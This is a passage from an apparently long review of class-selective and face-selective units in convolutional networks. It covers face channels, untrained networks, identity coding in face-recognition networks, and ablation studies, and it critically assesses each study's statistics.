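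Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) report in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* that category-selective tuning also emerges without labels, in networks trained with a contrastive objective. This objective rewards a network for giving similar outputs to altered copies of one image and different outputs to other images.

### Face channels in AlexNet

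AlexNet is convolutional, so a whole channel can respond to faces. Channel 151 of conv5, for example, responds to the faces of people, cats and lions. With their webcam program, Yosinski and colleagues also found channels in conv4 and conv5 that seemed to respond to text, flowers, fruit and shoulders. This surprised them, because they had thought that such information might be spread over many channels in every layer. They also noticed that the conv5 detectors were fairly stable, whereas camera noise alone changed the activations in fc6 and fc7. But they didn't measure how selective channel 151 was or count how many channels resembled it.

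Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, looked for face-selective channels in another copy of AlexNet. They averaged each conv5 channel's activation over all positions and compared its response to faces with its responses to 204 object categories. They counted a channel as face-selective if its response to faces was the highest, and significantly higher than its next-highest response.

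Four of the 256 channels passed the test. On average, they responded 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to the category with the next-strongest response, and the most selective channel responded 6.66 times as strongly. This comparison is stricter than the face-selectivity index, which compares faces with the average object. Channel 151 is not among the four, but channel numbering is arbitrary and differs between training runs. Together with the webcam demonstration, these figures are good evidence that AlexNet has a few channels that respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects.

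### AlexNet trained without faces

Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether these channels develop only if the training images include faces. They screened ImageNet with a face detector, and then two people looked through the remaining photographs. They removed images that showed the faces of humans or other primates, as well as cartoons and artefacts with human-like faces. They then dropped the classes with too few images left and trained a new AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 photographs in 736 classes.

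| | Normal AlexNet | Face-deprived AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels in conv5 | 4 | 2 |
| Response to faces ÷ response to runner-up | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Breadth of tuning | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy at sorting faces from objects | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |

The breadth of tuning is the square of a channel's mean response over the categories divided by the mean of its squared responses. It equals 1 if a channel responds equally to all 205 categories and 1/205 if it responds to only one. The face channels of the deprived network had a breadth of 0.71, so they also responded to many things other than faces.

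Xu and colleagues trained five more deprived networks, found one or two face-selective channels in each, and concluded that such channels can emerge without experience of faces. However, every channel must respond most strongly to some category. If the top categories of 256 channels were spread at random over 205 categories, each category would be the top one for 1.25 channels on average. Requiring a significant lead over the second-highest category would lower this number, but it is still close enough to one or two that faces may have no special status in these networks. Counting the channels that respond most strongly to each of the other 204 categories would resolve this.

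The deprived network's training images also included many animal faces, because the screening removed only primates and ImageNet has many photographs of dogs. A channel that had learned to respond to dogs' faces could respond weakly to human ones, much as channel 151 responds to cats. However, the deprived network was trained on only about half as many photographs as the normal one, which could account for some of its weaker selectivity.

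For the accuracies in the last two rows, Xu and colleagues replaced the deprived network's fully connected layers with new ones and trained these on labelled faces, 70 for the sorting task and 250 per person for the identification task. The accuracies show that conv5 contains enough information for new layers to learn both tasks, even if few of its channels prefer faces, but not that the deprived network could recognise faces by itself.

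### Face-selective units in untrained networks

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) report that face-selective units exist before any training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, they gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, using 200 of each to select units. They matched the pictures for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to any other category, with *p* below 0.001 in each comparison.

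In 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 conv5 units met this criterion, with a standard deviation of 63 between networks. That is about 0.6% of the units, compared with 0.5% in conv3 and conv4 and almost none in conv1 and conv2.

Baek and colleagues did not correct the *p*-values for the number of units tested. In a single comparison between two categories that don't differ, a two-sided threshold of 0.001 would let through about 22 of 43,264 units in favour of faces by chance. Since a unit had to pass against every other category, the number expected by chance is even lower, so chance can't explain 250 units.

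But a statistically reliable difference can be very small, and it needn't have much to do with faces. Each unit in a random network computes an arbitrary function of the pixels in its receptive field. The face pictures resemble each other in layout, with dark eyes and a dark mouth in similar places on a lighter oval. Among tens of thousands of such functions, some will give higher values for this layout than for the others. Other categories with a consistent layout should also have units that prefer them, and in one of the analyses 772 units preferred horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands, compared with 465 for faces.

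Baek and colleagues also conclude that faces are not special. They tested random networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found units selective for 39 of the classes. The number of units selective for a class correlated at 0.585 with how tightly the network's responses to that class clustered together. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2022) applied a similar procedure to nine object categories, including monitors, beds and chairs.

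To check whether the units respond to whole faces or only to parts such as eyes, Baek and colleagues compared intact faces with scrambled ones and with "texforms", which keep the texture of a face but destroy its arrangement. The units responded more strongly to intact faces than to either, and no more strongly to the altered faces than to other objects. The scrambled faces were among the pictures used to select the units, so the selection largely guaranteed a weaker response to them. The texforms are the better control because they were not used in the selection. They show that the arrangement matters, but a unit that responds most to two dark patches above a third would give the same result.

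The researchers used two methods to find the image that each unit prefers. In the first, they showed the network 2,500 bright and dark blobs at random positions, added them up in proportion to the unit's response, and repeated the process 100 times. In the second, they searched for the image from a generator that the unit responded to most strongly. Both methods produced face-like images for face-selective units. The generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, and this strong image prior may have contributed some of the likeness, but the blob method has no such prior.

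Baek and colleagues measured the likeness by correlating each preferred image, pixel by pixel, with the 200 faces they had used to select the units. We would expect units selected for their response to those faces to score well, so this is not independent evidence. The differences were also modest. In the closest comparison with another category, the face-selective unit's image was more face-like than the image for that category's unit about 58% of the time with the blob method and 62% with the generator.

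A classifier trained on the 465 face-selective units detected faces nearly as well as one trained on all 43,264 units. However, a classifier trained on units selective for other objects did about as well, so those units also carried information about faces.

### A property of positions, not of filters

Each of the 250 units is a single position in a channel, not a whole channel. Baek and colleagues counted positions separately because units that share a filter differed in their selectivity, and they found that no particular filters produced most of the face-selective units. Their result therefore doesn't show that a random network contains face filters like channel 151, which responds to a face wherever it appears in the image.

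They also report that individual units still preferred faces when the faces were moved, resized or rotated over a fairly wide range. This limits how much the units in a channel can differ. Neighbouring conv5 units are 16 pixels apart, so moving a picture by 16 pixels gives one unit the same input its neighbour had before, except near the edges. If a unit still prefers faces after that shift, its neighbour must have preferred them in the original position. The two findings are compatible only if the selective units in a channel form clusters and other parts of the channel show no preference.

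Raman and Hosoya had earlier included an untrained network when they compared networks with monkeys' face patches. Most of its response patterns were very different from those of the neurons, though some were surprisingly similar. The researchers suggest that convolution itself may explain these similarities.

### A test on new images

Five years later, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) directly challenged the untrained-network result in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. They tested 20 random networks, five copies each of AlexNet, two ResNets and a vision transformer. They used 288 pictures per category, from the same set Baek and colleagues had used, and required a *t*-value above 7 in the comparison with every other category. None of the 20 networks met this criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. In the methods, they write that "several"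 had no selective units, so some networks may have had units for one category. With a threshold of 3, selective units appeared, but their preferences didn't consistently carry over to a second set of images.

The thresholds in the two papers can be put on one scale because *t* equals *d*′ × √(*n*/2) for two categories with *n* images each. The last column shows how well a unit that just met the threshold could separate equal numbers of images from two categories, if its activations followed bell curves.

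| Criterion | Images per category | Smallest *d*′ that passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, *t* > 3 | 288 | 0.25 | 55% |
| Baek and colleagues, *p* < 0.001 | 200 | about 0.33 | 57% |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, *t* > 7 | 288 | 0.58 | 61% |

The second row is approximate because Baek and colleagues used a test based on ranks. The random networks failed the strictest criterion, which is notable because even that criterion admits poor detectors. This doesn't contradict the finding of Baek and colleagues, who required only a smaller difference.

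The papers disagree about whether the preferences generalise. Baek and colleagues found higher responses to four further sets of faces, but those sets contained no new objects for comparison. Dipani and Ratan Murty ran a more demanding test with new faces, bodies, scenes and objects. But they selected units with a lower threshold than Baek and colleagues, so they probably included more units that preferred the faces in the first set only by chance. The fairest comparison would test the units that pass the original criterion on new images of every category. The evidence so far suggests that random networks contain units with a weak preference for certain pictures of faces, but it is doubtful whether many of them prefer faces in general.

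### Networks that see faces in objects

People often see faces in electrical sockets, handbags and the fronts of cars, an effect called pareidolia. Images of these objects offer another way to find out what a network treats as a face, because they have the arrangement of a face without its skin, hair or eyes.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, retrained only the last layer of five ImageNet-trained networks, using about 12,900 photographs of faces and 12,700 of objects. The networks learned to tell the two apart with over 97% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on 300 pareidolia images and 300 ordinary objects. In a second experiment, they replaced ImageNet with Caltech-256, a smaller collection from which they had removed images of people, and trained each network both with and without the images of animals.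 Each cell in the table shows the share of pareidolia images, then the share of ordinary objects, that a network classified as faces.

| Network | ImageNet | Caltech-256 with animals | Caltech-256 without animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet169 | 20% / 6% | 47% / 38% | 52% / 41% |
| ResNet101 | 15% / 5% | 24% / 11% | 29% / 24% |
| VGG16 | 13% / 5% | 37% / 31% | 38% / 35% |
| VGG13 | 13% / 6% | 37% / 31% | 37% / 31% |
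| VGG11 | 15% / 7% | 38% / 32% | 37% / 35% |

Every network classified more of the pareidolia images as faces, though the difference was not significant for VGG11 and VGG16 when the training set contained no animals. The ImageNet networks also recognised 5 to 8 percentage points fewer faces when the faces were upside down, while turning objects upside down made little difference or slightly improved the results. This resembles the face inversion effect in people, who find upside-down faces unusually hard to recognise.

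Zhao and colleagues conclude that face processing can emerge from general object recognition, but their results support only the narrower claim that features learned from objects are useful for detecting faces. The last layer was trained on thousands of labelled faces, most of them presumably upright, and this alone could produce an inversion effect. Zhao and colleagues also state that faces in the ImageNet photographs were blurred, but ImageNet's organisers introduced the blurring in 2021, years after PyTorch released its weights for networks such as VGG16, so those networks had probably been trained on many clear faces. The Caltech-256 networks are a better test of learning without faces, but they misclassified a quarter to two fifths of ordinary objects as faces when their training had included no animals.

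The study also reports that 10% to 20% of the units feeding the last layer were "face units", meaning that they correlated with correct face classification at *p* below 0.05. With 300 images, a correlation of about 0.11 meets that threshold, and 5% of unrelated units would meet it by chance, so these units need not be strongly selective.

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, asked which training tasks produce face pareidolia. They trained five copies of VGG16 on different combinations of tasks and showed them 32 faces, 32 pareidolia images and 32 matched objects. For each layer, they measured whether the activations for pareidolia images were closer to those for faces or to those for objects.

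In the network trained only to categorise objects, the similarity between pareidolia images and faces grew with depth and reached a correlation of 0.31 in layer 13. In the network trained only to identify individual people, it never exceeded 0.12 and faded after the first few layers. Learning to recognise people thus sharply separated real faces from everything else, while learning about many kinds of object left pareidolia images closer to faces. Even in the object network, the last layers represented these images as more like objects than like faces.

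Gupta and Dobs also covered parts of the pareidolia images to see which regions led a network to classify them as faces. Only the network trained both to categorise objects and to identify people relied mainly on the "eyes", as humans do. The object-only network relied more on the "mouth", and the "eyes" mattered more when it classified an image as an object. A network can respond to face-like objects without using the features people use. These results describe whole layers and final decisions, so they don't show whether any single unit or channel is responsible.

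### What training adds

Baek and colleagues tested how training changes the face-selective units in their random networks. They trained one set of networks on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces, another on ordinary ImageNet, and a third on ImageNet plus a class of faces. The number of face-selective units fell in all three sets. The units' average selectivity, measured by *d*′, fell in the first two sets and rose in the third, whose face class used pictures from the study's own set of test faces.

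This is compatible with the strong face channels that Xu and colleagues found in an AlexNet trained on ordinary ImageNet, because the two studies measured different things. An average over every unit that passes a lenient test can fall while a handful of channels become highly selective, because training removes or changes many weak preferences and strengthens a few. Baek and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the network with a face class.

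Training on photographs that contain faces also changes how the face-selective channels respond. Xu and colleagues showed their networks 20 faces, upright and upside down. The two most selective channels in the normal AlexNet responded more strongly to the upright faces, while those in the deprived network showed no significant difference. Faces also activated fewer units within the face channels of the normal network than in the deprived one. Across conv5, the normal network responded more similarly to different faces and distinguished them more clearly from bowling pins, which neither network had seen as a class.

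Dipani and Ratan Murty found face-selective units in a wide range of trained networks, and the units' preferences held up on new images. Training therefore adds strong preferences that generalise, and the comparison with the deprived AlexNet suggests that the strongest ones depend on seeing faces, whether or not the faces are labelled. However, when Dipani and Ratan Murty replaced the still greyscale pictures with frames from colour videos, they found a very different set of "face-selective" units in the same networks.

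## What single units encode in networks trained to identify faces

A face-recognition network learns to match photographs of faces to people. Comparing its responses to faces and objects reveals little about how it does this, because a unit that responded equally to every face could not help tell people apart. It is more useful to study which differences between faces change a unit's activation. The activation could depend on who the person is, their sex, the direction they are facing, the shape of one part of the face, or a mixture of these.

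During training, the last layer usually has one unit per person in the training set. Because the network will have to recognise people outside that set, engineers often discard this layer after training and use the activations in the layer below as a description of each face. Two photographs with similar enough descriptions probably show the same person.

### Units that pick out one person

Early evidence suggested that single units were very informative. In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) trained a network called DeepID2+ on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. For each person in a separate test set, they looked for the unit in the description layer that best separated that person from everyone else. For some people, this unit was about 97% accurate, weighting recall and specificity equally. Other units separated faces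 by sex, race or age, although the training labels gave only identities.

As with the monarch units in AlexNet, this doesn't make them detectors for one person, because most images above the threshold can still show other people. The average unit was active for 57% of all faces. Some of the most informative units were almost always inactive for a particular person, so ranking photographs by activation would never reveal their connection to that person.

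Sun and colleagues also replaced every activation with a 1 if the unit was active and a 0 if it was not. The network's accuracy at judging whether two photographs showed the same person fell only from 98.7% to 97.7%. Most of the information therefore lies in which units are active. Such a code doesn't need a unit for each person, since 20 independent on-off units can produce over a million patterns.

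### How few units are enough

Parde, Hill and colleagues later measured how much identity information each unit carries in a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. They reported the work in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), published the following year as *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*. They tested the network on about 22,000 images of 3,531 people, using either all 512 units in its description layer or small random samples of them.

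Accuracy was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that two images of the same person have more similar descriptions than two images of different people. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two, and it varied little with which units were sampled.

The evidence suggests that this happens because each unit carries different information, which adds up quickly, rather than because all the units carry the same information and any few would do. In size, 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17. Every unit also distinguished between people. On average, differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's activation, with a minimum of 66%.

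The 69% is slightly inflated. With only about six images per person, even random activations would give about 16%, and correcting for this lowers the average to about 63%. The other 37% is variation between images of the same person. If *w* is this remaining share, and two units are independent with activations that follow bell curves, comparing the distances between descriptions gives

$$
\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{1+w}=\frac{1}{1.37}\approx 0.73
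$$

The table extends the calculation to larger samples.

| Units | AUC if units are independent | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The close match suggests that the network is resilient because many nearly independent units each carry a moderate amount of information about identity.

With an AUC of 0.95, an image of a different person still has a 5% chance of seeming more similar than an image of the right one. In a search through one image of each of the 3,531 people, about 177 strangers would on average rank above the correct match. Sixteen units are therefore enough to narrow down the candidates but not to identify one person among thousands.

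### Sex and viewpoint in the same units

The same units carry much less information about sex. Parde and colleagues found a significant difference between male and female faces in 71.5% of units, but on average sex explained only 0.45% of the variation in activation. That corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.14, so a typical unit alone would classify about 53% of faces correctly if the sexes were equally common. The best unit would classify about 58% correctly.

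The significance tests treated images of the same person as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. If we allow for this, roughly 6% of units might pass by chance, rather than the 0.01% implied by the stated threshold. That is still far below the 71.5% that passed, so most of the differences are probably real.

Together, the 512 units classified sex correctly for 91.1% of images. Small differences in individual units can produce this accuracy if they are independent, because the square of the combined *d*′ is then the sum of the squares of the units' *d*′ values. For 512 units, the combined *d*′ would be about 3.1, which gives an accuracy of about 94%.

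Viewpoint was even harder to read from single units. It had a significant effect on 54.7% of them but explained only 0.2% of the variation on average. All the units together predicted the horizontal angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees, but a random sample of 32 did no better than chance. The 0.2% figure may be too low, because this part of the analysis put left and right profiles in the same group. A unit whose activation rose steadily as the head turned from left to right could have shown no effect.

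### Why a unit's axis may be arbitrary

Parde and colleagues conclude that meaning lies in directions, which are weighted combinations of units, rather than in single units. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the network's descriptions of faces vary along them. Identity was clearest in roughly the first 150 of the 512 directions. Information about sex peaked in directions 2 to 10 and again around 164 to 202, and information about viewpoint peaked around 220 to 230. Each unit overlapped about equally with directions from all these ranges, so its activation mixed the three kinds of information.

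Their explanation is that training rewards the network for separating people, whichever units it uses to do so. A short calculation shows why this makes the units' axes arbitrary in the description layer. Let *f* be the list of 512 activations and *W* the weights that turn it into a score for each person. For any rotation *R*,

$$
Wf=(WR^{\top})(Rf)
$$

The right-hand side describes a network with different units but the same scores. With two units, for example, a rotation could turn the activations (3, 4) into (5, 0). If the other descriptions and the weights rotate the same way, the network's answers and training loss don't change.

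This argument does not apply to a layer followed by a rectifier. A rectifier turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), but if a rotation first changes (3, −4) to (5, 0), the rectifier has no effect. Rotating the layer before its rectifier therefore changes what the network computes, so training could favour some axes over others. The argument also shows only that units in the description layer need not line up with a meaningful property. The evidence that they don't is the overlap that Parde and colleagues measured in one network.

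To a neurophysiologist recording these units one at a time, most would appear to prefer certain people, and none would appear to respond to sex or viewpoint. The neurophysiologist would then miss that the population encodes both sex and viewpoint well. Calling the units "identity-tuned" would also be misleading, because a low activation can help identify a person as much as a high one.

### Identity-selective units in VGG-Face

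Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, are more optimistic about single units. They showed VGG-Face, a VGG-16 trained to recognise faces, ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. They called a unit identity-selective if its average activation differed significantly between celebrities (*p* < 0.01). They counted the unit as encoding any celebrity whose average was more than two standard deviations above the mean for all 50. Units that encoded one person were "single-identity" units, and those that encoded several were "multiple-identity" units.

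Both criteria are lenient. With 500 photographs, a unit can pass the significance test if identity explains about 15% of its variation, when chance alone would produce about 10%. All the units in Parde and colleagues' network would probably pass such a test. The second criterion will also label many units that don't respond specially to any one person. If a unit's 50 averages followed a bell curve, there would be a 68% chance that at least one was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

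The more informative test is whether the selected units also help to identify other faces. Wang and colleagues trained a new classifier on the activations in each layer and measured how well it told people apart. The identity-selective units could distinguish 50 other celebrities, while the remaining units could not, even when the two groups were the same size. The selected units also distinguished the original celebrities in four cartoon styles, in two-tone black-and-white images and upside down, though less accurately. They distinguished people in a separate set of caricatures too, but hardly helped to distinguish categories of object.

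The result for new celebrities is good evidence that the selected units respond to features that vary between people in general. It is also evidence against the units being specific to particular celebrities, because such units would be little help in distinguishing anyone else. A unit that responded to a narrow jaw, for instance, could have its highest average responses for two of the original 50 people and still help to distinguish 50 others.

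Many of the multiple-identity units fit this interpretation. Wang and colleagues mapped the faces in two dimensions, placing them close together if they produced similar activations in a layer. One axis of the map largely separated men from women. In fc6, 24.9% of the multiple-identity units encoded people who were neighbours on the map, and in fc7, 36.5% did. The units helped to determine the map, which would tend to bring the people they respond to closer together, but the finding still suggests that some of these units respond to a region of similar-looking faces.

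### What happens without those units

To test whether identity-selective units matter, Wang and colleagues set units to zero after every convolutional layer and again trained classifiers on the remaining activations.

| Units removed | Effect on telling people apart |
|---|---|
| random 10% | small loss, mainly in later layers |
| random 30% to 50% | large loss in later layers |
| random 70% to 90% | ability lost |
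| all single-identity units | similar to removing a random 10% |
| all multiple-identity units | similar to the intact network |
| both kinds | similar to removing a random 30% |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that identity-selective units are critical, but the table doesn't show that they matter more than other units. A fair comparison would remove the same number of randomly chosen units from each layer. If single-identity units make up about a tenth of the network, removing them does no more damage than removing any other tenth. Removing all the multiple-identity units has only a small effect, which also suggests that the network can do without many units that look selective.

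The damage built up from layer to layer. When Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the units from just one layer, later layers lost little information, unless that layer was the first. This agrees with the results from random samples of the 512-unit description. But the researchers trained a new classifier after the damage, so they measured what information was still available. The network's own last layer might have done worse.

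### One network for faces and objects

A network trained to recognise both faces and objects can develop partly separate systems of filters for the two tasks without being designed to do so. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They trained a VGG-16 on both tasks, ranked its filters by how much removing them reduced performance on each task, then removed the highest-ranked ones and tested the network again. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces selectively impaired face recognition.

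According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the network's early stages were general, and only its final stages relied on components dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said that they "didn't build anything face-ish" into the network. That is true of its architecture, but the network was trained on labels that distinguished individual people, so the result doesn't show that a network trained only on objects would develop a similar system.

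A filter can matter for face recognition without responding much more strongly to faces than to objects. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, Lado and Dobs (2025) scored each filter in a network's last convolutional layer on four measures of face selectivity and compared the scores with the same network's ranking from the removal experiments. The face-selectivity index agreed best with the ranking, with a correlation of −0.29. The sign is presumably negative because the most important filter has rank 1. Even this index accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank, so it is a poor guide to which filters matter for face recognition.

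The measures also gave different estimates of how common selectivity is. Across the five layers that Lado and Dobs tested, the index classified up to 20% of units as face-selective, while the other three measures never exceeded 3%. The estimates also depend on whether a study counts units or whole channels. For channels, *d*′ gave the highest estimate, at up to 35%.

Lado and Dobs then trained classifiers to distinguish 100 people using the activations of 96 channels chosen by each measure. All four sets of channels gave similar accuracy. Each measure may find useful channels, but the results of Parde and colleagues suggest that almost any 96 channels might contain enough information. Comparing each set with 96 random channels would distinguish between these explanations.

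### Facial features and monkey face cells

Experiments on monkeys provide more specific tests of what a unit encodes. Raman and Hosoya repeated several of them on the face-selective units of an AlexNet trained to identify people. One used photographs of 25 people from eight angles. In the intermediate layers, the pattern of activation depended mainly on the angle. In the last layer before the output, it depended more on the person, though frontal and profile views of the same face produced rather different patterns.

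Another experiment used cartoon faces with 19 adjustable features, such as the distance between the eyes. Most units in the early layers depended on only a few features, mainly large-scale ones such as the proportions of the face. Units in later layers tended to depend on more. In every layer, most units that responded to a feature had their highest activation at one extreme of its range and their lowest at the other. If a unit's activation is highest for widely spaced eyes, its low activations are just as informative about closely spaced ones. Labeling it a "wide-set eyes" unit because the photograph that activates it most shows such eyes would miss this.

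Neurons in monkeys also tend to respond most at the extremes, but the resemblance is limited. The network's last layers resembled the anterior face area of the monkey brain reasonably well, but no single layer matched the middle face area on all the tests. For example, when Raman and Hosoya varied the brightness of different parts of a cartoon face, the units' responses depended mostly on contrasts with the forehead, while the neurons' responses depended on contrasts involving the eyes and nose. A match on one test is therefore weak evidence that a unit and a neuron should be described the same way.

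Neurons can also change what they encode while the animal is looking at a picture. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes recordings from two face areas while monkeys viewed 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects. The researchers used a space of image features derived from AlexNet's fc6 and found the direction in it along which each neuron's response increased, separately for faces and for objects. At first both directions pointed towards face-like images, which is useful for detecting a face. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the direction for faces reversed along the main dimensions of this space in 62% of the neurons in the middle area, while the direction for objects stayed the same. The neurons also began to respond to finer differences between faces.

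Averaging over a neuron's whole response would mix the two codes and could misdescribe the neuron. This problem doesn't arise in AlexNet, where each unit has one activation per image. When the researchers applied the same analysis to units in fc6, the directions for faces and objects were correlated, as expected for units with a fixed direction in this space. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) notes that networks with such stable tuning may not fully model primate vision. Conversely, these neurons' change from detecting faces to telling them apart isn't evidence that a single unit in a feedforward network does both.

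## Removing or discouraging class-selective units

A unit can be highly selective for a class without helping the network to recognise it, because selectivity depends only on which images activate the unit, not on what later layers do with the activation. For example, if a unit responds only to monarch butterflies but later layers multiply its activation by zero, removing the unit would not change the network's answers.

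Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a unit. Researchers set the activation of a unit or a whole channel to zero, run the test images through the network again, and measure how much accuracy drops. In 2018, two research groups drew very different conclusions about selective units, largely because one averaged this drop over all classes and the other measured it for each class separately.

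### Selective channels that the network hardly misses

Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they ablated whole channels. They compared each unit's class-mean index with how much ablating it increased the network's loss on test images.

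Selective units were not especially important, judging by how much the loss increased when they were removed. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to increase the loss less than removing unselective ones. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In ResNet-50, too, selective channels mattered no more than others.

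Part of the −0.428 correlation may come from pooling the layers. Selectivity increased with depth, and ablations did more damage in early layers than in late ones. These two trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity had no effect on ablation damage within any layer.

Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 copies of a CIFAR-10 network, which differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. When they silenced more and more channels in each copy, the five that did best on new images withstood this better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, which lowers class selectivity, also made networks more robust to ablation. They suggested from these results that highly selective units "may actually be harmful to network performance", and that activation maximisation may mislead researchers who use it to study such units.

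The evidence of harm is indirect because batch normalisation changes much more about a network than its selectivity. Morcos and colleagues also acknowledged that they had measured only class selectivity, so their results might not apply to channels selective for features such as wheels or fur.

### Large losses in single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a selective channel's effect. If removing a channel lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on one of 1,000 classes and doesn't affect the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. Removing a channel that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on every class reduces overall accuracy by twice as much, although no class depends on that channel much.

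Zhou et al. (2018) ablated channels one at a time in AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Channel 115 in conv5 of the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. These two classes account for roughly half of the overall loss. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also affected fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

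The worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some loss of accuracy. Suppose that removing a channel switches 10% of the answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. With 200 test images per class, the change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the worst of 365 classes would lose 6 or 7 points by chance. The losses for bedrooms and waterfalls are much larger. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images in each, the worst class would lose 14 or 15 points by chance under the same assumption, so chance could easily explain a 10-point loss there.

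A control experiment also suggests that removing a channel does more concentrated damage than removing an arbitrary direction. Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's activations at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the channels, then removed one axis and rotated the activations back. The worst-affected class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a single channel.

The link between selectivity and importance was weak. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of about −0.22 between a channel's class selectivity and the change in accuracy on the worst-affected class when the channel is removed. (The sign is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change.) This correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective channels were critical for a class, but many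 were unimportant.

Selectivity was better for predicting which class would suffer than how much it would suffer. Zhou and colleagues used three copies of AlexNet to train a simple classifier that predicted the worst-affected class from a channel's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On two other copies, the classifier was right for 38% of the channels, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

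Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less, in agreement with Morcos and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' explanation works well for ImageNet but less well for CIFAR-10. Averaging over ImageNet's 1,000 classes hides almost any loss in one of them, but a 23-point loss in one of CIFAR-10's ten classes would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points. Yet Morcos and colleagues reported their strongest negative correlation on CIFAR-10.

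### Small groups of channels

Removing several channels makes the concentration clearer. Zhou and colleagues removed conv5 channels one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy for a given class. On average, removing five channels lowered accuracy for the class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels had almost no effect.

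Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16. They measured how accurately the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Channels removed, out of 512 | Ski resorts against other scenes | Accuracy over all scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
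| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Ski resorts are a typical case. Averaged over all classes, removing the 20 most important channels for each class reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. A class can therefore depend on about 4% of the channels in a layer. But the researchers chose these channels by how much accuracy fell when they were removed, so the result doesn't show that class selectivity would have identified them.

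### When removing a selective unit helps

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, applied the test to the fully connected layers. They deleted, one at a time, each of the 4,096 units in fc6 and fc7 of AlexNet and VGG-19. They tested each network on the five images it classified best in each ImageNet class.

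Deleting a single unit had a tiny effect. In AlexNet's fc6, deleting a very selective unit (index 0.96) lowered the loss by 0.051%, while deleting a less selective one (index 0.71) raised it by 0.293%. Across all fc6 units, the correlation between selectivity and damage from deletion was −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19. In fc7 it was close to −0.1 in both networks.

Deleting selective units improved performance for only a minority of them, although the paper's title suggests that it generally does. In AlexNet's fc6, about 2,048 units are more selective than the median unit. Deletion improved the loss for 597 of these (29%) and did harm or made no difference for the other 71%.

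Kanda and colleagues then found that deleting one of the 597 units typically worsened the loss for the class that the unit preferred and improved it for the others. The improvement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected units whose deletion improved the loss averaged over all 1,000 classes. The damage to the preferred class is more informative, and it agrees with what Zhou and colleagues had found in convolutional layers.

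When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once, accuracy was highest if the remaining units included both selective and "non-selective" ones. "Non-selective" is a relative label for every unit with a selectivity index below the median of 0.90, and they note that these units also responded to some images much more than to others.

### What ablating one unit can't show

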